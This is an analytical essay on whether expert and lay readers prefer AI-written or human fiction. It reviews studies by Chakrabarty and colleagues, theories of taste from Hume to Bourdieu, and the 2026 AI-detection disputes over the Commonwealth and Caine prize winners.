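Porter and Machery thought readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. The mood of a ChatGPT 3.5 imitation of T. S. Eliot is clear at once, which may not be true of a poem by Eliot himself. Some participants seem to have mistaken that difficulty for machine-generated incoherence. The model is long out of date, so the result is now useful mainly as evidence of how people judged the poems.

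A 2026 study in *Judgment and Decision Making* found a similar pattern in fiction. Its 1,682 adult participants rated ChatGPT's stories higher than human ones, and they gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written. A blind test removes the second effect, so it can make AI writing look more popular than it would be if readers knew AI wrote it.

These results would support the worry about raters' tastes if trained readers disliked the same texts. Testing that requires both groups to judge identical texts.

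### One assignment for writers and models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had general readers and trained writers judge short imitations of well-known authors. They recruited 28 writers from American MFA programs, including the Iowa Writers' Workshop and those at Michigan, Columbia and New York University. Five doctoral students in English literature helped choose the 50 prizewinning authors, among them Virginia Woolf, Ernest Hemingway and Han Kang.

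For each author, the writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of another passage. They wrote their own version of that passage in up to 450 words. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, which produced 150 human excerpts.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same assignment, and each wrote one excerpt per author. They used only the prompt and their existing training. The researchers paired every human excerpt with one AI excerpt for the same author.

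The 28 writers then served as the trained readers, though none judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates recruited through Prolific and born in the United States or Britain. Three trained readers and 19 general readers compared each pair. For writing quality, they chose the better excerpt, with instructions to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness. For style, they also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in voice.

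Nobody was told which excerpt came from a model. Readers had to justify each choice in a few sentences, and the researchers excluded anyone who used AI to write the justification or spent less than 30 seconds on a pair. The time limit caught only the most careless readers, since few people can read two 400-word excerpts that quickly. But having to give reasons made the task more thoughtful than most paid rating.

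### Opposite verdicts on prompted models

The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which readers chose the AI excerpt.

| Model | Quality, trained readers | Quality, general readers | Style, trained readers | Style, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.3 | 62.1 | 32.0 | 52.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.3 | 59.7 | 38.0 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.3 | 50.3 | 16.7 | 45.5 |

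Trained readers thought the human excerpt was better written about 73 percent of the time, while general readers preferred the AI excerpt about 57 percent of the time. GPT-4o did best among general readers but tied for last among trained readers. Claude came much closer to satisfying both groups. Trained readers chose its excerpts 43.3 percent of the time, with a margin of error that includes an even split, so most of their dislike of the AI excerpts was for the other two models.

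Chakrabarty and colleagues report these results mainly as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The researchers entered each choice in their data twice, once for each excerpt, and divided the odds that readers chose the AI text by the odds that they chose the human one. If readers choose the AI text with probability p, then

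odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means a preference for human writing. For quality, the ratio was 0.13 among trained readers and 1.82 among general readers. The formula squares the ordinary odds, which makes preferences look stronger than they are. The researchers describe the trained readers' ratios as a six- to eightfold preference for human writing, but these readers chose fewer than three human excerpts for every AI one.

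Trained readers also agreed with one another more than general readers did. On quality, kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for complete agreement) was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. General readers slightly preferred the models' writing on average but hardly agreed about which excerpts were better. A developer who asked one general reader to compare two literary passages would learn very little about what another would say. Agreement among trained readers does not by itself show that their judgments are right.

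Chakrabarty and colleagues cite as support a quiz that Roose and Thompson published in *The New York Times* in March 2026. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI text. With so many readers, chance variation among them can't explain the result, but the choice of passages could, because a few stronger human ones might have reversed such a small majority. Readers also knew from the title that the quiz was about whether AI or humans write better, so some may have voted for whichever passage they took to be human.

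### What each group noticed

One assignment came from Han Kang's *The White Book*, in which a young woman gives birth alone in early winter and the baby soon dies. Han's passage is plain and mostly records what the woman does. In Claude's version, the night is "like a blade of ice pressed against her spine" and the pain is like continents tearing apart. Both models described steam from a pot of boiling water. In Claude's version it rises like ghostly breath, and in GPT-4o's it curls upward "like the last prayers of the desperate".

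Nostalgebraist found this kind of imagery in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's unreleased model. A reader could admire any one of these comparisons, but together they draw attention away from the woman. One of the three human-written MFA versions does this too, describing the baby as "spun out of ice and glass" and the mother as frozen into a statue of grief.

The trained readers often cited such images as reasons for their choices. In an imitation of Tony Tulathimutte, a man announces by email that he is gay and finds that nobody minds. GPT-4o's version compared his draft subject lines to tarot cards and the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three trained readers preferred the human version. Two objected to the tarot cards, two objected to the spaghetti, and one asked why anybody's reactions would "unspool" in Technicolor. Two also complained that the last line explained what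 the story had already made clear. Russell and colleagues found that AI stories ten times as long also tended to state their themes.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared the reasons the two groups gave. General readers often said that the better excerpt flowed well or was easier to follow. When they praised its emotional effect, they seldom said how the writer had achieved it. Trained readers wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed point of view, what a detail revealed about a character, and whether an image suited the scene. They had all taught undergraduate writing classes, so explaining such judgements was part of their job.

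One general reader asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long". Wallace is known for very long sentences, so the writer may have imitated him well. But the complaint was reasonable, because the reader was judging quality and the screen for that task didn't show Wallace's passage. Many people who read for pleasure want prose that is clear and easy to read. Such preferences become a problem when a developer uses them to train a model that must also write like Wallace when a user asks.

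### How much clichés explain

Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to measure what the trained readers disliked by running every excerpt through Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-generated. Pangram flagged 97 percent of the prompted models' excerpts. The higher an excerpt's score, the less often trained readers chose it.

The researchers then counted clichés. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés in each excerpt, and two researchers checked the list separately and kept the phrases both accepted. They also measured other features of the prose. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third, clichés accounted for 16.4 percent of the link between Pangram's score and trained readers' choices. Three features together accounted for 25.4 percent.

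Clichés probably mattered, but roughly three quarters of the link remained unexplained. Pangram's score also adds little information beyond whether a human or an AI wrote the text, because almost every AI excerpt scored near 1 and most human excerpts scored near 0. A more direct test would be to have an editor remove only the clichés from the same excerpts, then show both versions to new readers.

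### Training GPT-4o on an author's books

The researchers chose 30 living authors from the original 50, bought their e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o summarized each passage. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author, training it to reproduce the original passages from their summaries. They left the passages that the MFA writers had imitated out of the training data.

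At this stage, each copy of the model learned from finished literary prose, much as a model learns from example answers, without using any rater's preferences. It then wrote one excerpt, which readers compared with the three human imitations of the same author. Three trained readers and 21 general readers judged each of the 90 resulting pairs.

Trained readers now preferred the AI text, choosing it 58 percent of the time for quality (odds ratio 1.87) and 74 percent for style. General readers chose it 70 percent of the time for quality (odds ratio 5.42) and 80 percent for style. Pangram flagged only 3 percent of these excerpts.

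In the new version of the Han Kang scene, the mother fills "the biggest rice bowl with water" and puts it on a gas burner, and the steam isn't a metaphor for anything. The Tulathimutte copy wrote in a funny, crowded style full of internet slang, and all three trained readers preferred it to the same human excerpt that had beaten GPT-4o's spaghetti passage. One reader praised its "idiosyncratic narrative voice".

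The trained readers didn't know who had written the texts in either round, so their earlier verdict can't have been simple hostility to machines. Part of what they disliked was a set of habits that further training could remove, so not every model must have them. Chakrabarty and colleagues blame the default GPT-4o's safe, polite manner on its post-training, the stage that includes learning from preferences.

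The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of those habits, though, because each copy was also trained on the author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 excerpts and whatever they remembered from their own reading. To separate the effect of losing the default manner from that of training on a particular author's work, researchers could ask the copy trained on Han Kang to imitate Ottessa Moshfegh from the original prompt. If trained readers liked the result just as much, losing the default manner would be enough to explain their preference; otherwise, much of the preference would come from training on the particular author's work.

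The researchers generated a new fine-tuned excerpt when the first copied text verbatim or left out part of the summary. They also had GPT-4o correct grammar, spelling, awkward phrases and lapses of logic in the fine-tuned excerpts. They describe no such correction for the human excerpts, and an MFA writer's imitation of Tulathimutte spells "fantasizing" as "fanatasizing". Readers had been told to consider fluency, so proofreading may have contributed to the 58 percent.

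### A complication for the worry about raters

The share of general readers who chose GPT-4o's writing for quality rose from 62 to 70 percent after fine-tuning. The first figure covers 50 authors and the second only 30, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but there is no sign of a fall. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account of RLHF in which preference training fitted GPT-4o closely to ordinary people's taste in literary prose. If it had, training the model to write differently should have made it less popular with them.

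One possible explanation is that the people who rated text to train GPT-4o mostly judged other kinds of writing, and the model then wrote fiction in a style they had liked in emails or advice. Another is that the reward model predicted their preferences inaccurately, as the reward models in *Beyond Correctness* often did for creative writing, and GPT-4o learned habits from it that neither group of readers especially wants.

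After the fine-tuning, general and trained readers now had the same overall preference, though they still differed in how strong it was. At least for these 30 authors, developers could have pleased both groups with the same change.

Some authors were easier to imitate than others. Readers thought the Cheryl Strayed copy was better written than the human-written excerpts 93 percent of the time, while Kazuo Ishiguro's and Min Jin Lee's copies each won just under half their comparisons for quality. Ishiguro's copy won 94 percent of its comparisons for style, so readers could find an excerpt closer to his voice without thinking it better written. Tulathimutte's copy won 56 percent for quality but only 18 percent for style. Each of these figures combines 63 judgements by general readers with nine by trained ones, so they mostly reflect general readers' taste. The amount of text in an author's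 books had no detectable effect on the results.

### Two papers about one experiment

In the 2026 paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon, experts preferred human writing in 82.7 percent of cases when models were only prompted, and AI writing in 62 percent after fine-tuning. These figures differ from 73 and 58 percent, so a reader could easily take them for an independent replication.

The two papers almost certainly draw on the same judgements. Both describe 28 writers, the same 50 authors, the same three models, and 150 and 90 pairs of excerpts. They print some of the same excerpts and readers' comments and have the same ethics approval number. Agreement among the trained readers also has the same range, 0.41 to 0.67. Chakrabarty and Dhillon refer to the other paper as contemporaneous work with a larger dataset. An abstract of that paper's first version, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *Readers Prefer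 Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), mentions 159 readers, which is the total of the 28 experts and 131 general readers in the 2026 paper.

The percentages differ because Chakrabarty and Dhillon counted each pair once, by majority vote, while the other analysis counted every reader's choice. A majority vote usually widens a lead. If each of three readers independently had a 73 percent chance of preferring the human text, the majority would prefer it about 82 percent of the time.

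Counted by pairs, the trained readers favored the fine-tuned AI excerpt in 56 of 90. If they had no real preference and the pairs were independent, a lead at least this large for either side would occur about 3% of the time. But each AI excerpt appears in three pairs, so a single very good one could win three times. The main analysis accounts for repeated judgements by the same reader but not for repeated texts. The evidence that fine-tuning ended the trained readers' preference for human writing is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made them prefer AI writing.

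The larger group of general readers changed one conclusion. With 131 general readers, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between them and trained writers after fine-tuning. With 516, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that general readers favored the AI text more often than trained writers did, 70 percent against 58. The smaller sample also doesn't support the 2026 abstract's claim that lay judges consistently preferred AI writing. When models were only prompted, the majority of general readers in that sample favored the AI text in 56 percent of pairs for quality but 47 percent for style.

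### Short imitations by writers who were also the judges

Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that a short excerpt isolates voice and style, which a writer has to sustain in any longer work. But readers cannot tell from 450 words whether a plot holds together or whether the author will reuse an image in the next chapter. Each fine-tuned copy wrote only one excerpt for the test, so readers could not have noticed if it repeated the same few effects across pieces, as models do when they write many stories about lighthouse keepers. The researchers also supplied the events of every scene, so the models did not have to invent any.

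Imitation was an unusual test for the human writers too. Chakrabarty and Dhillon concede that MFA-trained writers may not be especially good at it and may not do their best work for money. The experiment compares a model with paid imitators rather than with Han Kang herself. The researchers left the original passages out of the quality comparison because readers might have recognized them or found them online. An unpublished passage by a living author would have avoided this problem.

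Another problem is that the same 28 people were both writers and judges. They came from similar programs, and in the first round they may have preferred prose that resembled their classmates' writing. If so, that preference was too weak to last into the second round, when they judged the same human excerpts less favorably. Editors, critics or novelists who had taken no part in the writing would still have been better judges. The prompted models also date from 2024, and the writing of newer models may have lost some of these habits and gained others.

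### The judges learn what they chose

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty held hour-long video interviews with 21 of the 28 writers. Before the interview, each writer received a spreadsheet of 15 comparisons. In ten, another judge had preferred an AI excerpt to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred an AI excerpt to a colleague's work.

Many of the writers were shaken. One felt "pretty horrified" and had thought she was better at recognizing AI writing. Another went back to his own work to look for something a model couldn't mimic. A third was more disappointed that she had chosen AI text herself than that other people had, because "you want to always be picking the person".

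The writers' distress partly reflects what the researchers showed them. The spreadsheet contained only comparisons that the AI had won, although the same judges had usually preferred the human text to the prompted models' text. A representative sample would have shown a writer that her judgement separated people from prompted models fairly well. The interviews record how writers felt about choosing the AI text, which may not have been a mistake, but not how often they chose it.

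Some writers reconsidered their criteria. One said she had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have chosen the easier excerpt over the more unusual one. General readers said they valued something similar, which suggests that trained readers can also favor easy prose when they judge short passages in batches of ten, as these writers did. Others decided that the value of writing lay more in the process, or in the experience behind it, than in the finished sentences. They may be right, but they adopted this standard after learning who had written the texts, and no blind comparison could test it.

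Two of them questioned their own training. One said MFA programs push students to write in a "very specific and sort of odd way", and that many students arrive having read the same books. Another thought the programs have a "homogenizing impulse" no different from AI's. If they are right, three judges from these programs may agree about an excerpt partly because their teachers taught them to dislike the same things.

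## How far literary experts agree, and the prize disputes of 2026

The MFA writers' agreement about the imitations could reflect good judgement or just shared schooling. Psychologists who study creativity faced this problem long before language models existed, because they had to score poems and stories without an answer key.

### Scoring creativity by consensus

In the early 1980s the psychologist Teresa Amabile developed the Consensual Assessment Technique. Volunteers make something, such as a collage or a poem, and experts in that field rate how creative each piece is compared with the others. The experts work alone, without a scoring guide, and don't have to defend their ratings. The researcher then averages the ratings.

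The technique relies on whatever experts have in common when they use the word "creative", without a theory of what makes a poem creative. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, point out that Nobel Prizes and research grants are awarded by much the same procedure, and they accept that later generations may overturn the experts' verdicts. Expert panels usually reach a reliability above 0.70 and sometimes above 0.90, where 1 would mean that a second panel of the same kind and size would rate the pieces identically.

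Amabile also had artists, art teachers and psychologists rate collages by 22 girls aged seven to eleven. The artists' ratings correlated at 0.65 with the art teachers' and 0.44 with the psychologists', though with so few collages that difference could easily be chance. In another study, 14 people who weren't studying art rated 20 collages with a reliability of 0.93. Amabile didn't compare their ratings with experts' ratings of the same collages, so the raters could have been consistently wrong.

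### Ten poets and 106 students

Kaufman and colleagues gave 205 students ten minutes each to write a "SciFaiku", a three-line poem about science fiction with fewer than 17 syllables. Ten published poets (the experts) and 106 other students (the novices) then rated the poems' creativity from 1 to 6.

The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was only 0.216, so the students' ratings accounted for less than 5 percent of the variation in the poets' ratings.

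The poets also seemed harsher, with an average rating of 3.09 against the students' 4.47. But the published figures include a poem with an average student rating of 6.88, which is impossible on a six-point scale. If the students used a longer scale, the two averages can't be compared. The correlation would still be valid, because it doesn't depend on the units.

Careless rating by the students doesn't explain the low correlation. Random errors do weaken a correlation, and statisticians correct for them by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The students' average had a reliability of 0.935 and the poets' had 0.832, so the corrected figure is

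0.216 / √(0.935 × 0.832) ≈ 0.24

Even two panels of unlimited size would therefore have agreed hardly any better. As groups, the students and the poets had stable but different tastes in these poems.

The gap was much smaller for short fiction. In a companion study, Kaufman, Baer and Cole found a correlation of 0.71 between expert and novice ratings, so the two sets shared about half their variation. If experts are the right standard, novices could produce a usable ranking of stories but a nearly useless one of science-fiction haiku. Practice may explain the difference, since most students have read many more stories than poems. Kaufman and colleagues also mention an earlier study of gifted high-school students with a strong interest in creative writing. Those students' ratings were consistent and correlated significantly with experts'.

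The researchers found their ten poets through a website for former members of a poetry workshop. The poets may have agreed partly because of what they had learned in the workshop, just as the MFA writers may have agreed partly because of their training.

### What extra judges add

If single judges are inconsistent, a researcher can hire more of them. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k judges:

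reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the reliability of one judge, or roughly the correlation between the ratings of two judges picked at random. Averaging the ratings tends to cancel individual quirks and keep what the judges share. With ρ at 0.1, the average of five judges' ratings has a reliability of 0.36, and the average of thirty has a reliability of 0.77.

The formula can also be used to calculate ρ from the reliability and the number of raters. A reliability of 0.935 from 106 students implies a ρ of about 0.12, whereas 0.832 from ten poets implies about 0.33. The students' reliability was higher because there were more of them. Kaufman and colleagues calculate that ten students would have reached only 0.575.

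The same arithmetic applies to the test with 50 authors, because kappa plays nearly the same role as ρ for choices between two texts. On the quality of the prompted models' writing, kappa was 0.08 for general readers and 0.41 for trained ones. Each pair had 19 general readers, giving a reliability of about 0.62, and three trained readers, giving about 0.68. A researcher who wanted only consistency could choose the cheaper panel.

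But averaging can't remove a taste that all the judges share, such as a liking for rhyme, so adding judges makes the scores more reliable without making them more valid. The students and poets both gave reliable averages, but these differed so much that, if creativity is a single thing, at least one panel must have been measuring something else.

### Hume's critics

In his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste", David Hume tried to say which judges of art should be believed. He accepted that taste is a feeling and that a feeling can't be false, but he thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton. He defined the standard of taste as the "joint verdict" of critics who have sound sense and fine perception, have practice in judging and comparing many works, and are free of prejudice.

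Hume illustrates fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. Both find it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is empty and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

In Hume's anecdote, one man tastes leather in a cask of wine and another tastes iron, and a key on a leather thong is then found at the bottom. The key settles the matter because it doesn't depend on anyone's palate. No such physical evidence can confirm a judgment of a short story. For literature, Hume relied on time, observing that the Homer who pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier still pleased Paris and London. That is reasonable evidence for Homer, but this test can't be applied to a story that a model wrote last week.

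An obvious objection to Hume's theory is that it is circular, since we recognize good critics because they like good books. Hume replied that practice and prejudice are matters of fact. We can find out how much poetry someone has read, or hide the author's name from them, without asking what they like.

The experiments support part of Hume's account. Practised judges agreed with each other more about both the SciFaiku and the literary imitations. The MFA writers didn't know who had written each excerpt, which removed one kind of prejudice, but not any they had learned on their courses. Hume didn't expect perfect agreement either. He thought a reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age.

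Some complaints about AI fiction can be checked, roughly as the key in Hume's story confirmed what the kinsmen tasted in the wine. An editor who reads one story by a model may say that its central image feels second-hand. A researcher can generate a hundred more stories with the same model and count how often the image returns. If it appears in forty of them, the editor noticed something real that other readers missed, whether or not those readers mind it.

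### Bourdieu and the photograph of a cabbage

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave a much less flattering explanation of why educated people agree. His book *Distinction* (1979) drew on a survey of more than 1,200 people in France in the 1960s, whose tastes in music, painting and photography closely followed their schooling and social origins. When asked what would make a beautiful photograph, people with little education tended to name subjects such as a sunset or a first communion, while highly educated people were more willing to find beauty in a picture of cabbages or tree bark.

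Bourdieu argued that people need schooling, and some freedom from practical worries, to learn to ignore an obviously pretty subject. This taste therefore marks a person's class, and people use it to set themselves apart, mostly without meaning to. On this view, experts agree because they have been through the same institutions, and other people defer to them because those institutions have prestige.

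Hume and Bourdieu both predict that trained people will agree, so a high kappa doesn't favor either. Some evidence fits Bourdieu's account. Two of the MFA writers suspected that their programs make students write alike. Marcus Olang's elaborate school English also lost prestige without changing. It earned top marks in a Kenyan examination, but a reader later gave him less credit because they took it for ChatGPT's.

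The results for the fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o fit less well with the idea that experts tend to reject whatever is popular. General readers liked the copies' excerpts most, but trained readers also chose them for quality more than half the time.

The social origin of a taste doesn't show that the taste is mistaken. Someone may be able to follow a fugue only because his parents could afford piano lessons, but what he hears is still in the fugue. Bourdieu's account is a good reason to draw judges from several countries and kinds of education. If they still agree, a shared background is a less likely explanation.

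### Alexander on cheap effects

In 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposed an explanation that starts from nostalgebraist's complaint about "eyeball kicks", the striking images that crowd DeepSeek-R1's stories. In Alexander's view, artists show bad taste when they overuse tricks that almost everybody naturally likes and that even a poor artist can manage. People who have seen these tricks many times find them irritating. Artists with good taste avoid them, which leaves room for subtler patterns.

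Alexander compares R1's stories to the rainbow colors and smiling animals of a picture for toddlers. He also applies the idea to the Kenyan examination that Olang described, where candidates under pressure tried to sound clever for examiners. Alexander guesses that the examiners knew little more English than the candidates, though Olang doesn't describe his teachers that way. Alexander also assumes that people with little training rated R1's fiction, but DeepSeek reported that another model supplied the preferences. His definition of taste doesn't depend on either point.

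Alexander isn't sure that good taste should prevail. If artists give up every crude trick, and then every moderately crude one, they will end up making work that only a few connoisseurs can enjoy. He imagines a superintelligence that finds all human art crude and admires only what looks to us like a featureless sphere. We wouldn't give up our own art to suit it, so he asks why ordinary readers should defer to experts. His best answer is that experts get more pleasure from difficult art than other people get from easy art. He doubts this, because people with refined taste spend so much time complaining and because his daughter gets more joy from the song "Choo Choo Train" than he remembers getting from anything.

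The theory is incomplete. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' analysis, clichés, a rough measure of easy effects, accounted for only a small part of the link between AI-like prose and trained readers' dislike of it. Trained readers also objected to endings that explained too much, a problem that removing showy similes wouldn't fix.

Repeated exposure can also increase liking, which is one of the ideas behind typicality bias. An experiment could show which effect is stronger for AI fiction. Researchers could give general readers 50 stories by one model over a month, without showing them any expert opinions, and have them judge pairs of excerpts before and after. If their judgments moved closer to those of trained readers, reading alone would be enough to produce the change, and Bourdieu's explanation would be weaker. If they didn't, trained readers probably learned their objections from teachers.

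A shift toward the experts would also weaken Alexander's doubt. Even if experts don't enjoy books more than other people do, their irritation would help predict how other readers will feel after a few dozen stories. That matters for a model that millions of people use every day, but much less for someone who wants one poem for a birthday card.

### Readers with different priorities

Each of these accounts treats experts as a group with one taste. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, studied individual readers instead. They wanted to know why some studies find that people prefer AI stories and others find the reverse, so they combined five earlier collections, with 1,471 texts and judgements by 101 people.

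They described each text by 17 features that a computer can measure, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, how quickly the emotional tone changes and how predictable the words are. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two texts that person would prefer. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the model's predictions, which gave every reader a list of weights, and grouped readers with similar lists.

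The readers fell into two groups, which Marco and colleagues call "surface-focused" and "holistic". The surface-focused readers were mainly non-experts, and their choices depended most on readability and richness of language. The holistic readers were mainly experts, who gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and changes in emotion. The researchers conclude that measured literary quality depends on how well a text's features match a reader's priorities, and that evaluations should take account of who is reading.

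This is a plausible explanation of the conflicting studies, but the data can't isolate its effect because the groups read different texts. Sixty-eight of the 101 readers were business students who rated film synopses, and ten were paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who rated other stories. The 13 critics and writers rated texts from two other collections, where the human texts were by the novelist Patricio Pron or from *The New Yorker*. The experts may therefore have preferred human writing partly because they saw better human writing than the business students did.

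A feature's importance also doesn't show whether a reader likes it. If one reader loves long sentences and another hates them, sentence length would help predict both readers' choices and could receive the same weight for each. Two people in the same group might then disagree about every story.

Marco and colleagues assume that what counts as good writing depends on the reader. Their results fit this assumption but don't establish it, because Hume would also expect practised critics to attend to different things from beginners. The study does give a reason not to treat all disagreement as noise. If readers fall into groups with consistent but different priorities, averaging their scores can produce a ranking that matches no group's preferences.

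### "The Serpent in the Grove"

In 2026 two literary prizes became unplanned tests of expert judgement. The Commonwealth Foundation runs the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which is free to enter and accepts unpublished fiction. Judges read the entries without the authors' names and choose one winner from each of five regions, then an overall winner. The foundation's director-general, Razmi Farook, says in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that at least seven people read each winning story.

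The magazine *Granta* published the five regional winners on 12 May. The Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a 61-year-old Trinidadian, is about a man who tries and fails to kill his wife. On 18 May the writer Nabeel S. Qureshi claimed on Twitter that ChatGPT had generated the story, pointing to its "Not X, not Y, but Z" sentences and its descriptions of things that hum. Another user ran it through Pangram, the detector Chakrabarty and colleagues had used, which classified the whole story as AI-generated.

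Pangram's *AI is writing prize-winning fiction* (2026) reports that the company then tested every regional winner since 2012. It flagged three of the five from 2026 and one of the five from 2025. The flagged 2025 story had won the overall prize.

The Foundation doesn't use detectors on entries, because it would have to give unpublished work to a company without the writers' consent. In May it said that it had to operate on "the principle of trust" (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*). It then spent a month interviewing all five winners and examining their drafts, notes and time-stamped files. On 22 June it announced that it was satisfied that AI had not written the winning stories.

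*Granta*'s publisher had meanwhile asked Claude about Nazir's story, and Claude replied that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human" (The Indian Express, *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review*, 2026). Some news reports presented Claude's reply as the magazine's own finding. The reply is very weak evidence, since a general chatbot's opinion about a text has no known error rate. In June *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize.

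On 30 June Nazir won the overall prize. The chair of the judges, the novelist Louise Doughty, called his story original and deeply moving, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). Nazir has denied the allegations. The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026) reports his explanation that a chronic illness makes desk work difficult, so he dictates almost everything into his phone and then edits it lightly. One of the other two accused winners of 2026 also categorically denied the allegations.

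The Indian Express' *AI scandal fallout* (2026) reports that the Foundation has since postponed the opening of the next prize to January 2027 while it reviews its rules. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, whose writer is convinced that the winners used AI, adds that Pangram's chief executive offered to withdraw the accusations if the Foundation showed him persuasive evidence. The Foundation refused, saying its findings were confidential.

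### "The Blue Fighter"

The Caine Prize for African Writing is open to stories that have already appeared in print or online. The Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won it on 6 October 2026 for "The Blue Fighter", about a father in Harare whose obsession with exotic fish ruins his family. Five days later, the journalist Vauhini Vara reported in *The Atlantic* that the AI detector Pangram had classed the whole story as AI-generated except for a quotation from another author's poem. It had classed all 25 earlier Caine-winning stories, and an older story by Kundizeza, as human-written.

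Kundizeza denied using AI. He said the story draws on his own family's life during Zimbabwe's economic collapse (Mutsaka, 2026, *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize Winner Rejects Claim He Used AI*). He also rejected the comparison with his older story, saying that a writer can change style or improve a great deal in five years.

The Caine Prize opened a review on the day the article appeared. It interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator analyzed the data stored in Kundizeza's files. A statement on the prize's *Press* page describes four Word drafts representing up to 27 hours of work. It places the writing between April and June 2025 and mentions Kundizeza's correspondence with the poet whose work inspired him. On 11 November the trustees announced that they had found no evidence of generative AI, that the award stood and that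 the matter was closed. From 2027 the prize will require declarations about AI and give its judges guidance on raising concerns.

### What the detector's verdict is worth

Both organizers have cleared their winners, and nobody has established that a model wrote either story, but the evidence from the detector, Pangram, still needs an explanation. Pangram claims to mistake only one in 24,000 human texts for AI. The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* (2026) cites an independent test by University of Chicago economists that found a false-positive rate of at most one in 200.

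The prize's archive provides a rougher check. Pangram flagged none of the roughly 65 regional winners from 2012 to 2024. If people wrote all of them, that record is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 4.5 percent. Even at that rate, if errors were independent, the chance of three or more false alarms among five stories would be less than one in a thousand.

False alarms among the winning stories may not be independent, because juries chose those stories. If people wrote all 7,806 entries of 2026, an error rate of one in 200 would produce about 39 false alarms. A jury that liked the style that triggers them could pick several as winners. At one in 24,000, there would probably be no false alarms. A jury with the same taste would also have picked such stories before 2025, unless the style has become more common since people began reading and imitating chatbots. The low published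 error rates make this explanation unlikely, but they may not hold for new literary fiction by writers from many countries, or for stories dictated into a phone.

The accusations also raised the question of bias. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, calls detectors unreliable and biased against speakers of "non-standard" English. Pangram classed the earlier winners as human, and they included many African, Asian and Caribbean writers, which is evidence against a general bias of this kind in that detector. In Briefly News' *Difficult Conversation* (2026), Kundizeza complained instead that almost every major accusation of the past year had been against a writer who wasn't white. An accurate detector can still be used unfairly if journalists test some prizes and ignore others. Testing the winners of many prizes, including those that mostly go to white British and American writers,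 would show whether that has happened.

The organizers' evidence also has limits. Time-stamped drafts show that somebody worked on a document, but a person who spent 27 hours revising a chatbot's text could leave a similar record. Months of correspondence with a poet would be stronger evidence. The Caine Prize's decision is easier to assess than the Foundation's because the prize published a summary of its findings, though outsiders haven't seen the drafts in either case.

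The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the publisher of Thélyson Orélien, a Canadian-Haitian novelist, stopped working with him partly because of traces of AI in the data of some files. Orélien denies using AI, according to MyJoyOnline's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story*.

### If a model did write the stories

If the allegations are true, experienced readers preferred AI writing to thousands of human stories without recognizing that it was AI writing. That would suggest that literary training doesn't reliably keep readers from favoring a model's stylistic habits.

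A prize won by AI-assisted writing wouldn't contradict the trained readers' preference for human excerpts over those of the prompted models. In that experiment, each model wrote one excerpt from a fixed request. Someone entering a competition can ask for dozens of versions, keep the best and rewrite it. The prize would show what a person and a model can produce together this way, which may be far better than the model's usual work.

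It also would not prove that the winning stories are bad. New Statesman's *Don’t blame AI for bad writing* (2026) argued that Nazir's story fails regardless of who wrote it, because of its wooden rhetoric and clumsy similes, and that the judges' praise "suggests a deficiency among humans". This position is consistent, but it needs a standard of quality other than an expert jury's verdict. Anyone who takes that verdict as the standard, as Amabile's technique does, has to count the prize in the story's favor.

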